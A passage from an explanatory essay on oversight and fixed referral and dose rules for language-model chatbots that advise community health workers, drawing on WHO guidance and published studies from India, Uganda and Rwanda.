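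In an earlier study, oversight took about 60% as long as a full text consultation. A physician could therefore cover about 1.7 times as many patients, which would help a busy clinic but would not come close to serving a million ASHAs. Reviewing the AI's notes was also tiring because they were long.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version, built on Gemini 2.5, with 100 real patients before appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live. These supervisors never had to stop a conversation, and they spoke up about the content three times, once to correct a date. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, which the patients then discussed with their own clinicians. Those clinicians were supposed to receive the transcript before the visit, but in 27% of the surveys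 they completed, they reported having had no chance to read it or the summary.

### Choosing what to review

The trade-offs between the possible rules are easier to compare in the hypothetical clinic with 1,000 pieces of advice, 80 of them harmful. Suppose a remote clinician needs three minutes to review each piece of advice and catches three-quarters of the harmful ones she reads. The software marks 160 pieces of advice as low-confidence, including 32 of the 80 harmful ones.

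| Rule | Answers reviewed | Reviewer hours | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Review low-confidence answers | 160 | 8 | 24 | 56 |
| Review a random 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 3 | 77 |

When the clinician reviews low-confidence answers, she catches one harmful answer for every 20 minutes of work, compared with one every 50 minutes under the other two rules. But she never sees 48 of the 56 harmful answers that get through, because the software gave them high confidence. If the software's confidence were unrelated to whether an answer was harmful, she would catch about ten harmful answers in the same eight hours instead of 24.

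The random sample protects few patients directly, but it can reveal errors that the confidence signal misses. Suppose a government document contains a wrong dose that affects five of the 1,000 answers each month. The software finds the passage and gives those answers high confidence, so a clinician who reads only low-confidence answers will never see them. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them in any month, and about a 95% chance within a year. By then up to 60 workers may have received the wrong dose. But once a reviewer recognises the mistake, correcting the document fixes every later answer.

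Even a full review may come too late if the clinician reads an answer only after the ASHA has received it. CataractBot, an earlier chatbot for cataract patients that used the same software as ASHABot, answers immediately and sends an expert-verified version later. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, by Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, describes 24 weeks of its use. A patient preparing for surgery can usually wait for a correction, but an ASHA may already have left the mother's house when it arrives.

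Holding back every answer until a clinician approves it would solve this problem but remove much of the reason for using a model. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), the plan for a study of a voice assistant for Nigerian community health extension workers, presents on-demand advice as an alternative to telephone consultations that need ongoing supervision by a physician.

### Better signals of doubt

A system can look for signs of uncertainty other than an empty search. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* describes a model that learns local prescribing habits from patients' notes and doctors' prescriptions. The researchers save the model's instructions after each round of learning and use all the saved versions to estimate how uncertain a recommendation is. When the uncertainty is high, the system can defer to a clinician.

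Another option is to have several models grade an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such graders, suggests that disagreement between them could trigger a check by a person. It describes screening documents as a more feasible first use than decisions about care, which may need trials in real clinics beforehand.

It might also help if a chatbot put each question to the model in several wordings and passed it to a clinician when the answers differed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a September test of advice on how urgently patients need care, found that even strong models missed needed care and changed their recommendations when the wording changed in clinically irrelevant ways.

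All of these methods depend on disagreement, so, like the coloured warnings designed in Lahore, they miss errors that every version, grader or wording produces. A clinic using them would still need to check a sample of the high-confidence answers. In the hypothetical clinic, checking 5% of those would add only about two hours to the existing eight hours.

### A chatbot for the supervisors

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN combines two of these rules in a chatbot for ANMs, the workers ASHABot treats as experts. According to IDR, the chatbot operates in 31 districts in three states and answers questions about high-risk pregnancies, such as when swelling or bleeding requires urgent referral. Questions outside its scope go to doctors and public health experts on ARMMAN's staff. ARMMAN reviewed all of the first 500 queries in the initial rollout and now reviews 5% each month. The article does not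 name the model or report how many errors the reviewers found.

Starting with a full review makes sense because mistakes in the documents or instructions are likely to show up early. But 500 queries are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the reviewers had found no dangerous answers, the true rate could have been as high as about six in 1,000. ARMMAN could also return to full review for a while whenever it changes the model or the guidelines.

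ARMMAN's staff are better placed to help than the ANMs in the ASHABot study, because answering such questions is part of their job. But like any remote reviewer, they depend on what the worker types. If she doesn't mention that a feverish child has had convulsions, a doctor may approve the chatbot's advice to test for malaria.

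## Referral and dose rules that neither the worker nor the model can overrule

Software can withhold all advice until the worker has asked whether the child has had convulsions, which a remote doctor can't act on if nobody mentions them. If the answer is yes, a fixed rule called a mandatory referral trigger can direct the child to a health facility, whatever the model recommends and whatever the worker thinks of its recommendation. This demands less of the worker than reviewing the model's advice, because she only has to report what she sees and hears.

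Health agencies have used rules like these to let people with little training treat sick children safely since long before language models existed.

### The rules on paper

WHO's *Caring for the sick child in the community*, a booklet of charts for CHWs, covers children from two months up to five years. It lets workers treat diarrhoea, malaria and fast breathing (a sign of pneumonia) at home. But first the worker checks for 11 danger signs, and any one of them means urgent referral:

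| Ask the caregiver about | Look for |
|---|---|
| Cough for 14 days or more | Chest indrawing (the lower chest pulls in as the child breathes in) |
| Diarrhoea for 14 days or more | Unusual sleepiness or unconsciousness |
| Blood in the stool | A red reading on the strap that measures the upper arm, from six months of age |
| Fever for the last 7 days or more | Swelling of both feet |
| Convulsions | |
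| Inability to drink or feed | |
| Vomiting everything | |

A feverish child who has had convulsions may have meningitis, severe malaria or a fairly harmless seizure brought on by the fever. The worker doesn't have to tell these apart, since she refers the child in every case. She still needs some skill to spot the signs that require referral, such as chest indrawing, which is easy to miss in a crying child.

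The booklet makes doses simple too. These are its rules for a common malaria tablet that contains 20 mg of artemether and 120 mg of lumefantrine:

| Age | Each dose | How often | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months up to 3 years | 1 tablet | Twice a day for 3 days | 6 tablets |
| 3 years up to 5 years | 2 tablets | Twice a day for 3 days | 12 tablets |

Age bands let the worker choose a dose without scales or arithmetic. They are somewhat less accurate than weighing the child, because the right dose depends on weight. It doubles at 15 kg, so an unusually heavy two-year-old gets too little.

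WHO and UNICEF's training manual, *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014), teaches the worker that once she decides to refer a child, she should still start treatment, write a referral note and help the family reach the facility without delay.

### Building the rules around a model

A developer could build these rules into an app in four parts, starting with required questions. The app asks about each danger sign, and the worker taps "yes", "no" or "could not check". The model gives no advice until she has answered every question. A blank can't count as a "no", and "could not check" should lead to another attempt or a referral.

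A rule engine, ordinary software that applies fixed if-then rules, then processes her answers. A single "yes" produces a referral. The engine doesn't use the model's advice, so advice that sounds calm and plausible can't change the result.

The third part, a dose check, compares any dose in the advice with the official table for the child's age. The software has to pick the drug, strength and frequency out of a sentence, and it can get them wrong. It would be simpler to let the model name the drug and have the software print the dose from the table.

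The last part is one-way escalation, under which the model may add a referral but not cancel one:

Refer if: a danger sign is present, OR the model recommends referral, OR the worker wants to refer

If the model wrongly concludes that a child with a danger sign can wait, the referral still stands, and the worker can't remove it either. The app can't ensure that the child reaches hospital, but it can withhold the plan for home treatment, record that a referral was due and alert a supervisor.

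### One child and two errors

Suppose a CHW visits a two-year-old boy who weighs 12 kg and has had a fever for two days. She answers "no" to all 11 questions, and a malaria test is positive. The model correctly recommends artemether-lumefantrine, but at two tablets twice a day, which is the dose for a child of three or four. The software takes his age from the record, looks up the dose in the table and changes two tablets to one, whether or not the worker notices the error.

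The check depends on the age she typed. If she entered three instead of two, the table would also give two tablets, and the software would confirm the wrong dose. The check also wouldn't flag the wrong drug if the dose was right for that drug.

If the same boy had convulsions this morning, the model might suggest that the fever probably caused them and that he can stay at home if he is drinking. This false reassurance is hard to dispute because the explanation is often right for feverish two-year-olds. But the worker has tapped "yes" for convulsions, so the app shows a referral and hides the advice to stay at home. It also tells her to give him a 100 mg artesunate suppository to start malaria treatment on the way to the facility. The model can still help, for instance by explaining to his mother in her own language why he has to go.

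In a third version, the mother says that the boy went stiff and his eyes rolled back, but she doesn't use the word "convulsions". The worker taps "no" for convulsions and types her description into the notes. The rule engine finds no danger sign, but the model may recognise the description and add a referral, which is the main reason to let the model escalate cases. If the worker doesn't type the description, both the rule engine and the model will miss the danger sign.

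### Systems that already use fixed rules

No published study appears to have tested all four parts together with CHWs, but several systems use some of the parts, mostly with patients or better-trained staff.

The largest of these systems is TRACE, which the Indian non-profit Noora Health introduced in June 2026. Noora's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families on WhatsApp and have to spot the emergencies. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025) translates each message and picks out the symptoms from a list of 184. A rule engine with 231 rules written by clinicians then decides whether the message describes an emergency. Some rules need only one symptom, such as a seizure, while others need a combination. Burning urination in pregnancy,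 for example, counts as an emergency only with a fever.

The team compared TRACE with two simpler designs on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Design | Emergencies caught (of 147) | Emergencies missed | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' full rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
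| Model extracts symptoms, rule engine decides (TRACE) | 119 | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. Given the written rules, the model did about as well as the rule engine, and the small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. But the engine made mistakes traceable. In one case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she wasn't. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves without changing the model, and they have added 48 rules since the launch.

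TRACE still missed 19% of the emergencies in the test. Even a rule engine that applies its rules perfectly will miss an emergency if the model fails to extract the symptom or nobody has written a rule for it. TRACE also reads one message at a time and, unlike an app with required questions, doesn't ask about missing details.

Nurses can override TRACE, so its rules are not binding. In its first months it flagged 28,535 messages, and nurses marked 17.8% of them as false alarms. In the test, 38% of the flags were false. The test messages may have been harder, but nurses may also have left many false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues don't treat the nurses' corrections as definitive, because nurses work under time pressure. Nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before, but this is only mildly reassuring for the same reason.

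A chatbot for pregnant women in India comes closer to one-way escalation. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, describe how software screens each question before GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, can answer. The software uses fixed rules to catch clear emergencies and a search for similar meanings to catch vaguer ones. If it finds an emergency, it sends the woman a message that experts wrote in advance, which the model cannot soften. The model can still escalate questions that pass the screen. A severe headache with changes in vision during pregnancy counts as a crisis, so the chatbot should not tell a woman with possible pre-eclampsia to rest and wait.

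On 150 test cases, the screening and the model together caught 78 of 90 emergencies and raised false alarms in 9 of the 60 other cases. They missed two of the 45 cases that needed immediate care and ten of the 45 that needed care the same day. The test doesn't show how many emergencies the fixed rules caught by themselves. The prepared messages were only in English, which is a serious drawback for a woman who asks for help in Hindi or Assamese.

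*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a stricter version of one-way escalation for a service that sorts patients' cases by urgency. Certain terms trigger the label "critical" whatever the model's output, and the database rejects any record in which the rules have lowered a patient's urgency. The service never tells patients that their condition can wait, and it places cases the model couldn't classify ahead of those it rated urgent. But the developers write that the rule layer "changes nothing today", so the paper provides no evidence that such rules help patients.

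### Doses: refuse, filter or look up

Aletheia, a system for Ugandan clinicians, refuses to discuss doses for children so that it doesn't give wrong ones. It runs on a laptop without internet access and uses a small model based on Qwen2.5-3B. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (*Aletheia*, 2026) argue that a written instruction can't stop such a model from answering a question about a newborn's dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. Their software therefore screens the question before the model starts. It refuses only if the wording contains both a request and a hazard, so that it doesn't reject a note about a drug the patient has already had.

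The screen made no errors on 21 test questions, but only nine of these called for a refusal. A screen that misses more than a quarter of such questions could still get nine right in a row. Unlike a table lookup, a refusal also leaves the worker without a dose, so she may guess or ask a chatbot with no such screen.

*Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a filter that scans the model's answer for banned phrases, including certain unauthorised dosage instructions, and replaces unsafe text with an alert before the clinician sees it. A list of phrases is poorly suited to checking doses, since "two tablets" is right for a four-year-old and wrong for a two-year-old. To check the dose, the filter would also need the child's age and the dosing table.

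The simplest approach is to put the rules in the model's instructions. *MAM-AI* (2026), a system for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, tells its model to give immediate safety guidance and advise urgent referral for every "red-flag" case, such as fever in a newborn. This probably helps most of the time, but if the model leaves out the referral, nothing stops the answer from reaching the nurse.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule engine with language models given the same clinical guidelines. In one set of cases, the system with the rule engine reached the guideline's conclusion 96% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 92% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 84% and 75% for the best method that left the decision to the model. On another test the two approaches were almost level. These are small models, and Noora Health found no clear difference with a larger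 one, so the accuracy gap may be slight with the best models of late 2026. The engine would still always produce the same decision from the same answers, so a ministry could check its decisions in advance.

Lu and colleagues also found that the rules' results depend heavily on the facts they receive. When the model extracted the findings from lung cancer cases and fixed rules used them to work out the stage, the stage was exactly right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. A yes-or-no question about convulsions is far easier than staging a cancer, so there is good reason to have the worker tap the answer rather than have the model look for it in her notes.

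### When workers know the rule and don't refer

Workers may not follow referral rules, and two trials in south-western Uganda, which began in 2010, show how large that problem can be even without a language model. In these trials, 381 community health workers trained for three or four days to treat malaria and to refer children with severe signs, including convulsions, extreme weakness and a temperature of 38.5°C or more. Half the villages also got rapid malaria tests. Lal, Ndyomugenyi and colleagues (2016) examined the treatment registers from January 2011 to July 2012, after supervision had fallen from weekly visits to monthly meetings, in *Community health workers adherence to referral guidelines*.

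| | Area with moderate to high malaria | Area with low malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Children at 38.5°C or more whom CHWs did not refer | 860 of 1,463 (58.8%) | 131 of 420 (31.2%) |
| Referred, among those given malaria tablets | 16 of 709 (2.3%) | 39 of 146 (26.7%) |
| Referred, among those not given malaria tablets | 504 of 665 (75.8%) | 201 of 225 (89.3%) |

Workers seem to have treated the tablets as a substitute for referral. A positive test explained the fever and the tablets gave the worker a way to treat it, so the high temperature may no longer have worried her. A language model could easily have the same effect by offering a convincing diagnosis and a treatment. An app could prevent this by checking the temperature first and withholding the tablet dose until the worker has dealt with the referral.

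The figures don't mean that 59% of dangerously ill children stayed at home. A high temperature alone is not on WHO's list, and Lal and colleagues describe the Ugandan criteria as deliberately cautious. Some workers may have judged, often correctly, that a hot child with malaria would recover on tablets. Temperature was the only sign the workers recorded for every child, so the registers can't show how many children had convulsions or extreme weakness that nobody asked about, or how many of those children were referred.

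Artesunate suppositories are a more worrying example. A child with severe signs who receives one still needs full treatment at a health facility, so *Pre-referral artesunate treatment of childhood malaria in the community*, a training manual from TDR, a research programme based at WHO, teaches the drug and the referral together. Yet *Referral Patterns of Community Health Workers Diagnosing and Treating Malaria* (2016), a companion paper from the same trials, reports that workers in the area with more malaria did not refer 10 of the 70 children they gave the suppository (14.3%). In the other area, they did not refer one of 59.

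Ten children are too few for a precise rate. All 47 children in the first area who had a recorded high fever and got a suppository were referred, so the ten without a referral probably had lower or missing temperatures. Some of them may not have needed the drug. But a worker who gave it correctly had already recognised a severe illness, so failing to spot the danger sign can't explain the missing referral in those cases. Software could close this gap with one more rule that creates a referral whenever a worker records a suppository.

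A referral in the register may not get the child to a facility either. The companion paper cites two small studies, in Tanzania and Sierra Leone, which found that very few referred children reached one. In the area with more malaria, the workers recorded 2,760 referrals but returned only 260 referral forms. The researchers suggest that the workers may have referred children only verbally, in which case the clinic would have had no note about the child's signs. Workers there were also less likely to refer a child with a high fever at weekends and in the rainy season.

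An app can't reopen a closed clinic or clear a flooded road, but it could show which facility is open, print the reason for the referral and remind the worker to check the next day whether the child arrived. A binding rule may also make records less reliable. If a "yes" to convulsions always locks the screen, a worker who is sure that the family won't travel can tap "no" to get the tablets. Supervisors would then see perfect adherence. Similarly, fewer red alerts in Kenya could have meant that officers had learned to avoid them.

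### Illnesses that are not on the list

The WHO list covers children from two months up to five years. The pregnant woman with a headache and blurred vision has none of its danger signs, and neither would a newborn with a fever of one day. An app that serves all these patients needs a separate list for each group and must apply the right one. The woman with a blood pressure of 167 was missed because of this kind of gap in the rules.

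As a catch-all, WHO tells workers to refer a child with any condition they can't manage. This works when the problem is obviously unfamiliar, such as a burn, but not when a dangerous illness looks like an ordinary one, because the worker believes she can manage it. The model's breadth is useful here, since it may suggest a disease that isn't on the list. If it doesn't, the worker again has to judge the model's advice herself, which she may not be able to do.

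Another safeguard in the charts is a second visit. Three days after treating a child at home, the worker sees him again and refers him urgently if he is worse or no better. This gives her a chance to catch what the first visit missed, although three days is too long to wait if the child has meningitis.

### Too many referrals

A missed emergency can kill and an unnecessary trip usually doesn't, which is a reason to make referral triggers very sensitive. But when severe illness is rare, even a fairly accurate trigger refers mostly children who are not severely ill. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sick children are severely ill. A narrow trigger catches 70% of them and refers 2% of the others, while a broad one catches 90% but refers 10% of the others.

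| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill children referred (of 10) | 7 | 9 |
| Other children referred (of 990) | 20 | 99 |
| Severely ill children who arrive, if 80% of families go | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Severely ill children who arrive, if 50% of families go | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The broad trigger finds two more severely ill children but causes 79 more unnecessary trips, or about 40 for each extra child. If a trip costs a family a day's wages, getting one more severely ill child to treatment costs about 40 days' wages, which seems well worth it. The 79 trips would also add about a day's work for a clinical officer and lengthen queues for other patients. According to Walusimbi and colleagues, one officer in rural eastern Uganda may already see 80 to 120 patients a day.

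The calculation changes if families stop believing the referrals. Suppose 80% of referred families go when the trigger is narrow, but only 50% go when it is broad, because people in the village have made several wasted trips. Then 5.6 severely ill children reach care with the narrow trigger and 4.5 with the broad one. The broad trigger gets more of these children to care only if more than about 62% of families still go. A health ministry could measure that share by counting arrivals, and it might reasonably choose a broad trigger for villages near a hospital and a narrower one for villages a day's journey away.

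One-way escalation makes over-referral worse, because the model can add referrals but never remove any. About 90% of the Indian chatbot's escalations in testing were correct, but 60% of the test cases were emergencies. With the same error rates and only 10 emergencies among 1,000 questions, it would escalate about nine of the emergencies and 149 of the other questions, so only one escalation in 18 would be correct. Real questions were apparently easier. Of 781 questions from women, only four triggered the emergency message, and experts agreed with all four.

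Fixed rules can also reduce referrals. CHW Central (2026), a website about community health worker (CHW) programmes, reports on a smartphone tool in Rwanda that guided CHWs through symptom checks and decisions about treatment or referral. Referrals to health facilities fell by about 24% after the tool was introduced. Workers may have treated more children and adults correctly at home, but referrals would also have fallen if they had missed more cases of serious illness. The evaluation, *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* (2026), calls for close follow-up to detect patients who get worse.

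### Comparing workers and a model in Rwanda

To choose a trigger well, a ministry needs to know how often workers and models each get referrals right. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to measure this in two Rwandan districts by recording 800 consultations by about 100 CHWs. Half the CHWs would follow the national decision rules on paper and half in a smartphone app. Software would transcribe each conversation and translate it into English. GPT-4 would then decide whether to refer the patient, without seeing the CHW's decision. Panels of three Rwandan general practitioners would judge both decisions.

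The researchers assumed that the CHWs would be right about 73% of the time and designed the study to detect an advantage of 15 to 20 percentage points for the model. The 73% comes from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which compared models with local clinicians on CHWs' written questions. Answering a written question differs from deciding whether to refer a patient, so the figure was only a planning assumption. Recruitment began in July 2025, and the team expected results by that December, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

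The pending results will provide little evidence about emergencies, because the study excludes patients who need immediate care. It also excludes people who are unwilling or unable to go to a health centre if referred. It therefore mainly tests less obvious referrals, for patients who would probably act on them.

In the main analysis, GPT-4 and the doctors both work from the transcript. If the CHW sees a child's chest pulling in but doesn't mention it aloud, neither will have that information. A second analysis partly addresses this by adding what happened to the patient over the next 5 to 14 days.

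The CHWs' care doesn't depend on the model's output, so the study can't show whether they would accept a wrong decision from it or resist a right one. But the recordings could help test one-way escalation, in which either the CHW or GPT-4 can trigger a referral. Researchers could apply this rule to each patient, then compare the extra sick patients found with the extra unnecessary trips. The rule would add little if GPT-4 mostly repeats the CHW's mistakes, but if it identifies sick patients the CHW misses, more of them could be referred without the CHW having to recognise errors in the model's advice.
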